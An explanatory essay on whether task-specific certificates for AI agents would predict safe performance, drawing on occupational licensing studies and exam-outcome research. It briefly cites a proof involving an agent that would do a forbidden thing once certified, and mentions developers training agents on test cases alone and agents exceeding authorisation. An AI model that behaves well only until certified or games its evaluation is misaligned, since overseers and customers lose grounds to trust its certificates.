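# Would certifying AI agents for specific tasks predict safe performance?

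## What a certificate claims and what it means for it to predict

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as browsers, databases or payment systems. A retailer might use one to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent finds the order, compares the request with the returns policy, and either refunds the customer's card or hands the case to a member of staff. Suppose the developer sells this agent with a task-specific certificate, meaning a tester's statement that it is fit for one defined task under stated conditions. The certificate might cover refunds of up to $200 for clothing shops. The retailer wants to know how often, over the next 100,000 requests, the agent will pay the wrong person, pay too much, or send one customer's address to another.

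Before the sale, the tester only ran the certified system (the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards) on a set of test cases and compared its behaviour with a list of requirements. The certificate records that test. The retailer wants to use it to predict how the system will behave, but the certificate may have no predictive value even if the tester was competent and honest.

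### Titles, permissions and procedures

The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US states, describes three levels of credential for human workers. Under registration, a worker gives the state a name, an address and a list of services but doesn't have to prove any training. Under certification, anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the criteria may call themselves certified. Under licensing, only people with a licence may do the work. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, licences "convey a legal authority to work in an occupation", and a certification alone does not.

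A credential's name does not reliably show whether it is a certificate or a licence. A "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home must hold the certificate before providing certain services, so the National Governors Association counts the credential as a licence. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, make the same point about teachers. Agents may well end up with credentials that give them more than a title but less than a licence. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, an economic model of agents that operate a user's online accounts, propose a rule under which a platform may turn away an uncertified agent but may not turn away a certified one merely because it is a machine.

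For the retailer, what the tester examined matters more than the credential's legal force. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two main international standards bodies' vocabulary for this field, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. The assessment can cover a product, a system, a person or an organisation. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, uses "certification" only for attestation by a third party independent of both supplier and user.

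A certificate for an organisation is easy to mistake for a certificate for its product. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* warns customers that ISO 9001, the best-known management standard, sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI counterpart. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), which sets rules for the auditors, says that certificate covers the management system of an organisation that provides, develops or uses AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard with the EU AI Act, which targets individual AI systems. So a retailer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on the refund agent's sales page learns that an auditor approved of how the developer manages its AI work. Good management may be associated with safe agents, but certification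 doesn't require the auditor to test this agent on refund requests.

A certificate for the agent's own behaviour comes closer to predicting safe performance, but how close depends on its requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012), which covers bodies that certify products, states that product certification aims to give confidence that a product fulfils specified requirements. An agent required to log every payment can meet that requirement while paying the wrong people. The 2020 vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms a claim about events that have already happened or results already obtained, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Anyone with the logs can verify a test score, but the retailer needs validation of a claim about the agent's future use.

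### Three ways a credential could make agents safer

A credential might work by screening out bad agents. The tester fails them, and they stay out of the job because the law or a platform bars them or buyers refuse them. Some of the screening can happen before any test. In Zhang and Xu's model, developers differ in how cheaply they can build capable and compliant agents, and under certain conditions those above a cut-off pay for certification and those below it don't. Zhang and Xu add that this sorting is useful only when the standard tracks genuine risk; a costly and opaque standard sorts developers by budget.

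It might also work by making developers improve their agents in order to pass. The same model puts numbers on this. Risk to others falls as the developer invests, according to

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ × investment),

where ρ₀ is the risk with no investment and ρ₁ is how effectively investment reduces it. With the illustrative values that Zhang and Xu use (ρ₀ = 0.15, ρ₁ = 2), a certifier who caps risk at 0.10 forces an investment of 0.25 units, and one who caps it at 0.05 forces a full unit. Halving the permitted risk quadruples the investment, and because the cost of investment in the model rises with its square, the developer pays sixteen times as much for it. If the certificate is worth having at that price, and the developer would otherwise have invested less, the developer invests exactly enough to pass and then stops.

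The remaining route is information, which doesn't require anyone to forbid anything. A retailer who can tell better agents from worse ones can buy a better one, or let a certified agent pay out $200 on its own while a person approves every payment by an uncertified one. An insurer can use the same information to set a premium.

Screening and information both need the test to predict. If passing agents behave no better with real customers than failing ones, screening removes agents at random and the result gives the buyer no useful information. Improvement can happen without prediction. If every developer reads the requirements, finds the same flaw in how its agent matches names to accounts, and fixes it, and every agent then passes, the result cannot predict which agents will do better, but retailers still suffer fewer wrong payments. Improvement does require that the work developers do to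 pass also reduces harm in use. Zhang and Xu assume this in their formula, but a developer who trains an agent on the test cases alone would break the assumption.

A fall in harm after a certification scheme begins would be good, but it wouldn't show that the score predicts anything, because developers may simply have done better work. A test might also rank agents very accurately even if no developer changes any code in response.

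### What the test would have to predict

The outcome measure is the result in real use that the certificate is supposed to predict, such as the number of harmful errors per 1,000 refund requests. Somebody has to decide which errors count as harmful. A payment to a stranger's card counts, but a wrongful refusal is harder to classify because it leaves the customer out of pocket, yet the retailer can put it right with an apology. A simple count also weights every error equally, so fifty overpayments of $2 count fifty times as much as one leak of a customer's address.

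An agent is competent if it finishes the task and safe if it does no harm, whether or not it finishes. The refund agent can succeed unsafely by paying the correct amount but copying another customer's details into the confirmation email. It can also fail safely by passing a case to a person when it cannot find the order. In an invented example, one agent completes 950 of 1,000 requests and makes 20 harmful errors, while another completes 800, hands over nearly all the rest, and makes one harmful error. A test that counts only completed refunds would rank the first agent higher. A test that counts only harm would pass a useless agent that hands over every case. The certificate therefore needs a minimum for competence and a separate limit on harm. Zhang and Xu include a similar rule, under which a certified agent loses its protection if it exceeds the user's authorisation or ignores a revocation,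 even if it finishes the task.

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts the outcome measure. It depends on a chain of four inferences, all of which must hold, that Margolis and colleagues take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. For the refund agent, the tester must have marked each test request correctly (scoring). The agent must be likely to score about the same on other requests from the same pool (generalisation). Its behaviour on such requests must resemble its behaviour with real customers, real money and a live payment system (extrapolation). And the score must justify the decision somebody makes with it, such as issuing the certificate (interpretation and use). The retailer is most interested in extrapolation, but Margolis and colleagues report that testing organisations find evidence for it much harder to produce than evidence for scoring and generalisation.

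People who design tests for humans are often careful not to claim that the tests predict job performance. ETS's *Validity for Licensing Tests*, written for users of its American teacher examinations, quotes the testing profession's 2014 standards, under which credentialing examinations are "not intended to predict individual performance in a specific job". They provide evidence that a candidate has the knowledge, skills and judgment the work requires, and they keep out people who lack them. A buyer who reads an AI agent's certificate as a forecast of harmful errors takes it to claim more than a teaching licence does. That isn't a reason to give up on such a certificate, but as Margolis and colleagues say, more ambitious claims need more evidence.

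Kane argues that correlating a score with another measure creates the need for a new validity argument about that measure. For example, if the retailer learns of wrong payments only when customers complain, its count will leave out nearly all overpayments, because few customers complain about them. A test could match that count closely and still miss much of the harm.

### False passes and false fails

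A certificate turns a score into a yes or a no, so an unsafe system may receive it (a false pass) or a safe one may be refused it (a false fail). Inspectors of physical goods have long faced the same problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the international body for legal metrology, gives the example of mercury in waste water. A sample conforms if its true mercury concentration is within the permitted range, but the inspector has only an uncertain measurement of it. ISO/IEC (2012) calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A tester can reduce either risk by moving the acceptance limit, but doing so increases the other.

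*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any method which certifies only safe agents must miss some safe ones. Part of the proof uses an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it, and would do the forbidden thing if it found that it had been. Because the method certifies only safe agents, it can never certify this one. The agent therefore never does the forbidden thing, so it is safe but uncertified. The theorem covers every program anyone could write, and it doesn't show how common such cases are among agents people actually sell. A tester who deals with a narrow class, such as agents whose payment tool refuses anything above $200, may be able to prove that limit for all of them. For a practical scheme, how often it certifies unsafe agents and misses safe ones matters more than whether either error could be eliminated.

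### One hundred refund agents

Suppose developers submit 100 refund agents. Call an agent unsafe if it would make more than some agreed number of harmful errors per 1,000 requests in real use, and suppose that 30 of the 100 are unsafe. The test passes 95% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe ones. (All these figures are invented.)

Of the 70 safe agents, 66.5 pass on average and 3.5 fail. Of the 30 unsafe agents, 6 pass and 24 fail. The tester issues 72.5 certificates on average, 6 of them to unsafe agents. So 8.3% of certified agents are unsafe, compared with 30% of all the agents submitted. A failure is also informative, because 87% of the agents that fail (24 of 27.5) are unsafe.

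Vrieze, in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, gives the general formula in terms of medical-style diagnosis. Put in terms of certificates, with u for the share of unsafe agents among those submitted, it becomes

share of certified agents that are unsafe = 0.20u / (0.20u + 0.95(1 − u)).

The test stays the same in every row below. Only the mix of agents changes.

| Unsafe agents per 100 submitted | Certificates issued | Certificates to unsafe agents | Unsafe share of certified agents |
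|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.25 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 87.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 30 | 72.5 | 6 | 8.3% |
| 50 | 57.5 | 10 | 17.4% |
| 70 | 42.5 | 14 | 32.9% |
| 90 | 27.5 | 18 | 65.5% |

A tester could truthfully advertise that the test "catches 80% of unsafe agents" in every one of these markets, but in the last one, a certified agent is more likely than not to be unsafe. People easily confuse the share of unsafe agents that a test catches with the share of certified agents that are unsafe. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the psychologists Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues make this kind of mistake in 1955, treating the chance of a sign given a diagnosis as the chance of the diagnosis given the sign.

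Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, also held that a test should produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. In the market with 5 unsafe agents in 100, a tester who certified every agent unseen would be right 95 times. The test is right 94.25 times, so by this standard it is worse than no test. But it also reduces the number of unsafe agents in circulation from 5 to 1, while rejecting 4.75 safe ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a false pass does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a false fail, which is probably true for software that can move money.

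The number of false passes understates the harm they do. Suppose a safe agent makes 1 harmful error per 1,000 refunds, an unsafe one makes 20, and all agents handle the same number of refunds. The average is 6.7 harmful errors per 1,000 refunds across all 100 agents and 2.6 across the certified ones, but the 6 false passes cause nearly two thirds of the certified agents' errors.

The retailer will not find u, the share of submitted agents that are unsafe, on the certificate. But a tester who knows the pass rates for safe and unsafe agents can calculate it from the overall pass rate. Here u equals (0.95 − pass rate) / 0.75, so if 72.5% of agents pass, about 30% of those submitted were unsafe. The two separate pass rates are harder to find. To learn that 20% of unsafe agents pass, somebody has to observe agents in use, including those that failed, and find out which were unsafe. Margolis and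 colleagues call the full comparison impossible for human licences, because people who fail never get to practise. Voluntary certification could allow the comparison, since people without the certificate can still do the work.

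## What licensing human workers did to quality, prices and entry

Some comparison is possible even when a licence is compulsory, because the requirement applies only within certain borders and legislatures introduce and repeal it. Economists have studied what licences achieve by comparing people who did the same job with and without one in different places or years.

This research covers two easily confused questions: whether licence holders do better work than people without a licence, and whether customers get better service after a state introduces a licence or makes it harder to get.

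A licence can show who does good work even when the law requiring it makes homes more dangerous. In an invented example, 1,000 homes need rewiring. Careful electricians do 600 of them and leave a dangerous fault in 1 home in 100. Careless electricians do the other 400 and leave a fault in 5 homes in 100, which makes 26 faults in total. The state then requires electricians to pass an exam, which every careful electrician passes and every careless one fails. The careful electricians raise their prices and take on 700 homes. The other 300 owners do their own wiring and leave a fault in 10 homes in 100, so the total rises to 37.

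The retailer considering a refund agent wants to know whether certified agents do better than uncertified ones. Most research on licensing is about the effects of laws, so it bears on that question only indirectly.

### Uber drivers with and without a licence

*Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers* (Hall, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering a question like the retailer's. It uses Uber's trip records. An Uber driver in New York City needs a licence, which requires a defensive driving course, a class on wheelchair-accessible vehicles, a 24-hour course for drivers of hired vehicles and a fingerprint check. The licence costs at least $2,000. Drivers in neighbouring New Jersey don't need one, but New York City drivers may pick up passengers there too. Uber's app chooses drivers mainly by who is nearest, regardless of licence, so whether a passenger in New Jersey gets a licensed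 driver is largely a matter of chance.

Jason Hicks published an earlier version of the comparison in his doctoral dissertation, *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*. According to the US Department of Labor's 2026 review, the dissertation covered 481,474 New Jersey trips by licensed drivers and 983,114 by unlicensed ones. Hicks compared trips where the nearest driver was licensed and the second nearest was unlicensed, or the reverse, so either could easily have got the job. He measured passengers' star ratings and used sensor data on hard braking and hard acceleration.

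In New Jersey, licensed drivers got slightly worse ratings but drove slightly more smoothly. In an early draft by Hall and colleagues, their ratings were about 0.05 stars lower, compared with an average of nearly 4.8, and their share of hard brakes was about 0.4 percentage points lower, compared with about 7%.

Houston required drivers to hold a licence and pass a fingerprint check until May 2017, when a Texas law overrode the rule and let unlicensed drivers in. Hicks compared 83,415 trips by drivers who had held the old licence with 80,733 trips by drivers who hadn't. The Department of Labor reports that the licensed drivers in this comparison got better ratings but braked hard more often. Both results are the reverse of those in New Jersey. In the 2026 version, Hall and colleagues find no consistent evidence in either place that licensing improves ratings or driving. In Houston, they find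 no detectable difference between the newcomers and the previously licensed drivers on either measure, although the two groups differ markedly in age and experience.

The dispatch rule makes the trips comparable, but not the drivers, so the Department of Labor rated the dissertation's evidence about the causal effect of licensing as low. That is a serious problem for a city deciding whether to require the course. It matters less to a passenger who only wants a forecast, because a licence could predict a smoother ride even if it merely attracted smoother drivers. But licensed drivers drove slightly more smoothly in New Jersey and slightly more roughly in Houston, so a passenger who relied on the licence would have gained almost nothing.

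The outcome measures were also crude. About 86% of rated Uber trips in the United States got five stars, so ratings do little to distinguish better drivers. Hard braking is at best a proxy for crashes, and neither measure would detect the rare assault that a fingerprint check might prevent. Uber had an interest in the result, and Jonathan Hall worked there when the early draft came out, though Hicks and Morris Kleiner, another co-author, were not under contract with the company.

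### Home repairs

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a website where Americans hire people such as painters and interior designers. A customer describes a job, and several professionals send quotes. The customer sees each professional's price, star rating and number of reviews, and a badge if the site has verified a licence. The 2020 working paper describes data on more than a million requests.

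The site took a few days to verify a licence after a professional uploaded it, so the researchers could compare the same people just before and just after the badge appeared, when nothing else about them had changed. The badge had no detectable effect on their chance of getting hired, whereas a first review raised it immediately. They also surveyed people who had bought home improvements in the previous year. Fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence, and most of that group learned this when they signed the contract.

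This part of the study measures how customers choose, not whether licensed painters paint better. Some professionals without a badge probably had a licence they never uploaded.

To measure the effect of licensing laws, the researchers scored each state's rules for each occupation by how much they demanded in areas such as education and training, then compared similar jobs under stricter and looser rules. Stricter rules went with fewer quotes and higher prices, but customers didn't give better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine (2026), in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing*, found similar results in a larger study of 38 occupations and 15 million US businesses. Licensing went with fewer businesses per person, and consumer ratings were generally no better and sometimes worse.

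Ratings reflect only what customers notice. A homeowner can judge whether the electrician was punctual and the lights work, but not whether a loose connection inside the wall will start a fire years later. Farronato and colleagues admit this, and add that they may have too little data to detect very rare but serious mistakes. Customers can also miss the refund agent's worst errors. A shopper who gets a prompt refund will rate the agent highly even if it has sent the shopper's address to a stranger. These two studies are therefore good evidence that licences don't improve ordinary service, but weak evidence about whether they improve safety.

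### Midwives, 1900 to 1940

The best evidence on how licensing affects an outcome as unmistakable as maternal death comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. At that time, about 700 American women died for every 100,000 live births. Nearly half of these deaths came from puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants often carried on their hands. Most women gave birth at home, attended by one doctor or midwife, and in most states anyone could work as a midwife.

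Between 1900 and 1940, 22 US states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require midwives to have a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in states that passed such a law with the change over the same years in states that didn't. It had figures from before and after the law for 18 states. Licensing cut maternal deaths by 7–8%.

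That figure covers all births, including those that doctors attended. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws did not change that share, and if the whole fall occurred among midwives' patients, then deaths among those patients fell by about 18% (7.3 divided by 40).

Growing knowledge of germs in the states that licensed midwives doesn't seem to explain the fall in maternal deaths, because it should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unconnected with childbirth, and those didn't fall. Maternal deaths also weren't already falling faster in these states before the laws. Anderson and colleagues found no rise in other deaths among women aged 15 to 44, which would be expected if midwives had hidden maternal deaths by reporting another cause. In data from 539 towns and cities, some of which licensed midwives before their states did,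 the estimated fall in maternal deaths was 6.7% in the most demanding version of the analysis and larger in the others.

The laws' requirements varied widely. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, mostly on cleanliness, what not to do, and when to call a doctor. Even these laws cut deaths by about 5%. Laws that required an exam had no detectably larger effect. Laws that required graduation from a school of midwifery seem to have reduced deaths more, but the difference could be due to chance. The laws had a stronger effect in cities, where by many accounts officials enforced them more strictly.

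The midwifery laws saved lives, but Anderson and colleagues did not compare midwives who passed with midwives who failed. Teaching every applicant to wash her hands and then licensing all of them might have saved as many lives, even though the license would not have shown which midwives were safer. Instruction and exams had similar results, which suggests that teaching accounted for much of the benefit.

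Licensing helped here, though it seems to do little for Uber passengers and homeowners, partly because the harm was large to start with, so a modest improvement in practice showed up in the death statistics. The workers also lacked some simple and important knowledge. Many had no formal training, and the market had no rules. Most later studies look at what happens when a state adds requirements for people who already have a good deal of training. In one that Anderson and colleagues describe, Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than recruits from other states, though basic dental work cost more in those states with the strictest rules.

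Families also had no good way to judge a midwife. An untrained midwife typically attended one or two births a year. Even at two a year and the average death rate, she would have lost about one mother in 77 years, so her neighbours could learn almost nothing from her record. Reputation was no better guide. The public thought doctors more competent, and richer women were turning to them, but studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife.

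In a study of US births from 1989 to 2021, the economist Kiser found that licensing midwives who aren't nurses increased home births by 20–30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These laws gave women a wider choice of attendant, so they don't repeat the earlier experiment, but the results suggest that the gains of 1900–1940 came from the conditions of the time. A task-specific certificate for AI agents would be most likely to bring similar gains where errors do serious harm, many developers omit some known precaution, and buyers can't spot the errors themselves.

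### Teachers, florists and the rest of the literature

Teachers are the other well-known exception. Farronato and colleagues, who say studies rarely find that licensing raises quality, cite work by their co-author Bradley Larsen in which stricter requirements for teachers were associated with better results, mainly in high-income areas. That pattern fits a 1986 model by the economist Carl Shapiro, in which licensing helps customers who want high quality and hurts those who would rather pay less.

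The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* has 29 entries on licensing and quality going back to the 1970s, including eight studies of teachers. The Institute's verdicts on how licensing affected quality are grouped by occupation below.

| Occupation | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Midwives, doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
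| Real estate agents and brokers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Accountants | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Others (florists, contractors, pilots and so on) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| All | 5 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 29 |

The institute, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, chose the studies and judged their results. Two of the studies are its own, and *Prior Research Findings* describes both. In one, florists who didn't know the purpose of the exercise scored bouquets from licensed florists in Louisiana and unlicensed florists in Texas, and found no difference. The other compared Tripadvisor reviews of tour guides in Washington, DC, before and after the city repealed its exam, and also found none.

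Counting studies also gives the study of bouquets as much weight as the study of 40 years of maternal deaths. Findings also depend on the question studied, as two of the teacher entries show. Both appeared in 2008 and used students' test scores in New York City. Donald Boyd and colleagues examined what happened as the gap in teachers' qualifications between schools narrowed, and the institute codes their result as positive. Thomas Kane and colleagues examined what can be learned about a teacher's effectiveness from certification, and the institute codes their result as no effect. Both results can hold if certification is a poor guide to individual teachers but schools still gain from a better-qualified staff.

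The three positive results for real estate are based on complaints and disciplinary actions. A licence might reduce complaints because real estate agents behave better, or because the exam teaches them how to avoid trouble with the regulator.

Even with these reservations, only 5 of the 29 entries are plainly positive, and the list mostly covers ordinary service and test scores. A designer shouldn't assume that a credential improves quality just because it is hard to get.

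### What licensing costs

Licensing's effects on wages and entry are easier to measure. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2019) compared each occupation across states that do and don't license it, allowing for general differences between states and between occupations. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin doesn't. Going from no licensing to full licensing raised an occupation's wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut the number of workers by 29%. Workers also spent about 0.4 more years in education.

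*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combined surveys from 44 countries and also found higher pay among licensed workers, who earned 6–19% more than comparable unlicensed ones. Some of that gap may reflect differences in ability that the surveys didn't record.

Licensing can also make it harder for workers to move, because a licence from one state may not be valid in another. Center for Jobs' *Occupational Licensing Reduces Interstate Mobility* (2026) describes a study by Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner, who found that licensing reduces moves between states. Farronato and colleagues cite research on nurses that casts some doubt on this effect, so it may vary by occupation.

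Kleiner and Soltas also estimated that licensing reduces the surplus in an occupation by about 12%. The surplus is the total benefit that workers and customers get from trading the occupation's services. Workers bear about 70% of the loss, because higher wages make up for only 60% of the cost of their compulsory training. Customers bear the rest.

The customers' share is small because customers seem to value licensed work more. Kleiner and Soltas infer this from spending. If people thought a licensed barber was no better than an unlicensed one, they would cut back as much as usual when prices rose. They cut back less, and Kleiner and Soltas's model counts the difference as extra willingness to pay, which offsets about 80% of the price increase. If a licence raises the price of a haircut by $10, the average customer values the haircut $8 more and is $2 worse off.

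The 80% measures what customers believe, so it doesn't show that quality rises by four fifths as much as price. Customers may be right, perhaps about things that ratings miss, or they may overestimate what a licence guarantees. The finding can be reconciled with the home-repair customers who took no notice of a badge. Somebody who assumes that every electrician has a licence may pay more for electricians in general without checking a particular one. A certificate for AI agents could raise prices in the same way, whether or not it predicted safe performance.

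The estimate also has limits that matter for safety. It assumes that licensing affects only workers and their customers, and that customers judge the value of training correctly. Kleiner and Soltas give construction as a case where the first assumption may fail, because a badly built wall can fall on a passer-by. The 12% applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't, so it doesn't cover doctors or lawyers, whom every state licenses.

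### Why the effects on quality are so weak

Most licences are based on what applicants have put into qualifying. A 2012 study of some low- and medium-skilled jobs, cited in an early draft by Hall and colleagues, found that the average licence required around nine months of education and training. The Institute for Justice notes that states may also require barbers and massage therapists to pay fees, reach a minimum age and pass an exam. None of these requirements records how well someone does the job. The exam comes closest, and some exam scores predict how patients fare, but completing nine months of classes mainly shows that the applicant could afford them. The instruction for midwives was also an input, but it was brief, and it worked because it dealt with the actual cause of death. A certificate for AI agents could avoid this weakness by testing behaviour directly, but not if it gave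 credit for hours of testing or pages of documentation.

Legislatures also commonly exempt existing workers from new requirements, a practice known as grandfathering. Hall and colleagues point out in the early draft that it then takes many years for those workers to retire and for better-educated entrants to outnumber them. A study that measures the effect two years after the law therefore mostly covers people who never had to meet the new standard. The midwifery results fit this account. Deaths were about 6–7% lower one or two years after a law took effect, and about 8–11% lower after five years or more.

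A licence could still protect customers if licensing boards revoked it for bad work. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Licensing Racket* (2025) that boards often fail to do this. According to Freakonomics Radio's *Is Professional Licensing a Racket?*, they let bad workers stay and exclude good ones. If Allensworth is right, a licence is evidence that its holder once met the entry requirements, but much weaker evidence of how well they have worked since.

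Where customers can judge the work, reviews may already do most of what a licence is supposed to do. Farronato and colleagues (2024) find some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. A careless painter soon gets bad reviews and few offers, with or without a licence. A licence is then most useful against harm that customers can't see, or that is too rare to show up in one worker's record. An AI agent that handles thousands of requests a day builds up a record far faster than a human worker could, but the record is only useful if somebody finds and counts the errors.

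When licensing reduces the number of workers, some customers go without or turn to a worse substitute, like the 300 homeowners who did their own wiring. Those who can least afford the higher price are the most likely to do so. The remaining workers face less competition and may take less care. Supply has become tight in US medicine, for example. The economics blog Conversable Economist reports that the US population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places for medical doctors grew by only 34%. The country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The blog recommends Janna Johnson's 2026 survey, *Occupational Licensing in the United States*, as an introduction to the subject.

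The midwifery laws don't seem to have reduced entry in the same way. Anderson and colleagues found that the number of women who gave midwifery as their occupation didn't fall, and perhaps rose slightly. They couldn't count the untrained neighbours and relatives who also helped at births, so the total supply may still have fallen. But a licence that requires a little instruction from a county nurse keeps out far fewer people than one that requires many months of training.

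Existing workers gain from high barriers to entry and have often helped create them. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced licensing laws for more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. States licensed riskier occupations earlier and more widely, which fits the aim of protecting the public. But in nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of a state professional association's founding. Over time, licences spread to jobs where the case for protecting customers was weaker. States eventually replaced more than half of their milder rules, such as voluntary certification and registration, with compulsory licences, which they rarely repealed.

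## When examination scores predict good work, and what carries over to agents

A licensing law combines an examination with courses, fees and limits on entry, so researchers can learn little about the examination itself from the law's effects. They can study the examination more directly by checking whether, among people with the same licence, those with higher marks do less harm. They have done this most thoroughly with doctors, because examining boards keep the marks, hospitals record deaths, and researchers can link the two.

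### Marks and deaths in American hospitals

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 American hospitalists, doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay. All had finished their training between 2016 and 2018. The researchers linked each doctor's score on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification examination, and supervisors' ratings from the end of training, to 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for patients' characteristics and doctors' experience.

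Patients whose doctor scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctor scored in the bottom quarter. Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so the difference is about 0.28 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 360 admissions (95% confidence interval: about one per 220 to one per 920). After 30 days the relative difference had shrunk to 3.5%, but 8.8% of patients had died by then, so the absolute difference was still about 0.3 points. The survival advantage in the first week therefore seems to have lasted through the month, though the 30-day estimate is imprecise.

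The supervisors' ratings predicted none of the outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than patients of poorly rated ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the rating for medical knowledge did not predict the outcomes, although according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) it was meant to measure the same competency as the examination. One plausible reason is that every candidate takes the same examination, while each training programme rates its own trainees in its own way. For somebody buying a refund agent, a pilot customer's good opinion of it is probably weaker evidence than a standard test.

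High scorers also called in specialists 2.4% more often. The difference is small, but it suggests that their knowledge included when to ask for help. The refund agent needs the same ability when it decides whether to hand a case to a person.

Unlike ABIM's voluntary certificate, the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) is compulsory. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) covers 150,907 patients whom 1,744 doctors treated in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic lung disease or stroke. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average doctor and one who outscores five sixths of the others) was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.89 to 0.99, only just excludes no effect. With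 2.7% of patients dying, the difference is about one fewer death per 640 patients.

Abulela and colleagues also estimated that 5% of the variation in mortality lies between doctors and 12% between hospitals. Most of the rest comes from the patients and from chance. By their figures, the score accounts for only about 2% of the differences between doctors. A hospital that hired by score alone would get slightly safer doctors on average but would still misjudge many individuals. The choice of hospital also matters more than the choice of doctor. Something similar could easily be true of the refund agent, which may do well at a shop with tidy order records and badly at one where two customers often share an account.

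### A disputed study, and who pays the researchers

ABIM (2025) announced a similar finding for its newer continuing assessment, in which doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions every three months. The study covered more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 hospital stays. Seven-day mortality was about 8% lower among patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays.

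The researchers compared each doctor's first-year score with deaths in the two years *before* the doctor joined the scheme. Because the deaths preceded the test, the study is weaker evidence that scores predict outcomes. Sensible Medicine's *Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved* makes this objection and adds that the doctors had chosen to enrol, that a different but reasonable analysis might have found nothing, and that a hospitalist is one of very many influences on whether a patient dies. It calls the difference "pure noise", which goes too far, because Gray and colleagues found a difference of the same relative size using another examination. But both studies come from researchers at the same organisation, so the second is only a partial check on the first.

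Sensible Medicine suggests settling the question with a randomised trial comparing ABIM's testing with ordinary medical education. The trial would be useful, but it would show whether taking the tests makes doctors better, not whether the scores identify doctors who were already better.

Needless care, like deaths, was less common among patients of doctors with higher scores. Vandergrift, Landon and Weng (2026), in *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance*, studied 7,089 general internists and counted tests and scans that rarely help, such as prostate cancer blood tests for men over 75. A patient had a 28.6% chance of receiving at least one if the doctor scored in the top quarter, and a 31.0% chance if the doctor scored in the bottom quarter.

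Examining boards produced much of this evidence about their own examinations. Bradley Gray works for ABIM, as do three of the four people who wrote the 2025 study. Abulela and colleagues worked within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the licensing examination's data, and nobody outside can obtain the records to repeat the analysis. All of the data are observational. Nobody assigned patients to doctors at random, so low scorers may have had sicker patients in ways the records miss. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the literature for the British regulator and found 24 papers with any evidence on whether such examinations are valid. Scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but no study had established that the examinations caused better care.

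Correlation is enough for a forecast, as with Uber's licensed drivers. The cause of the correlation matters when applying the same examination to a different kind of candidate.

### British sanctions and Ethiopian anaesthetists

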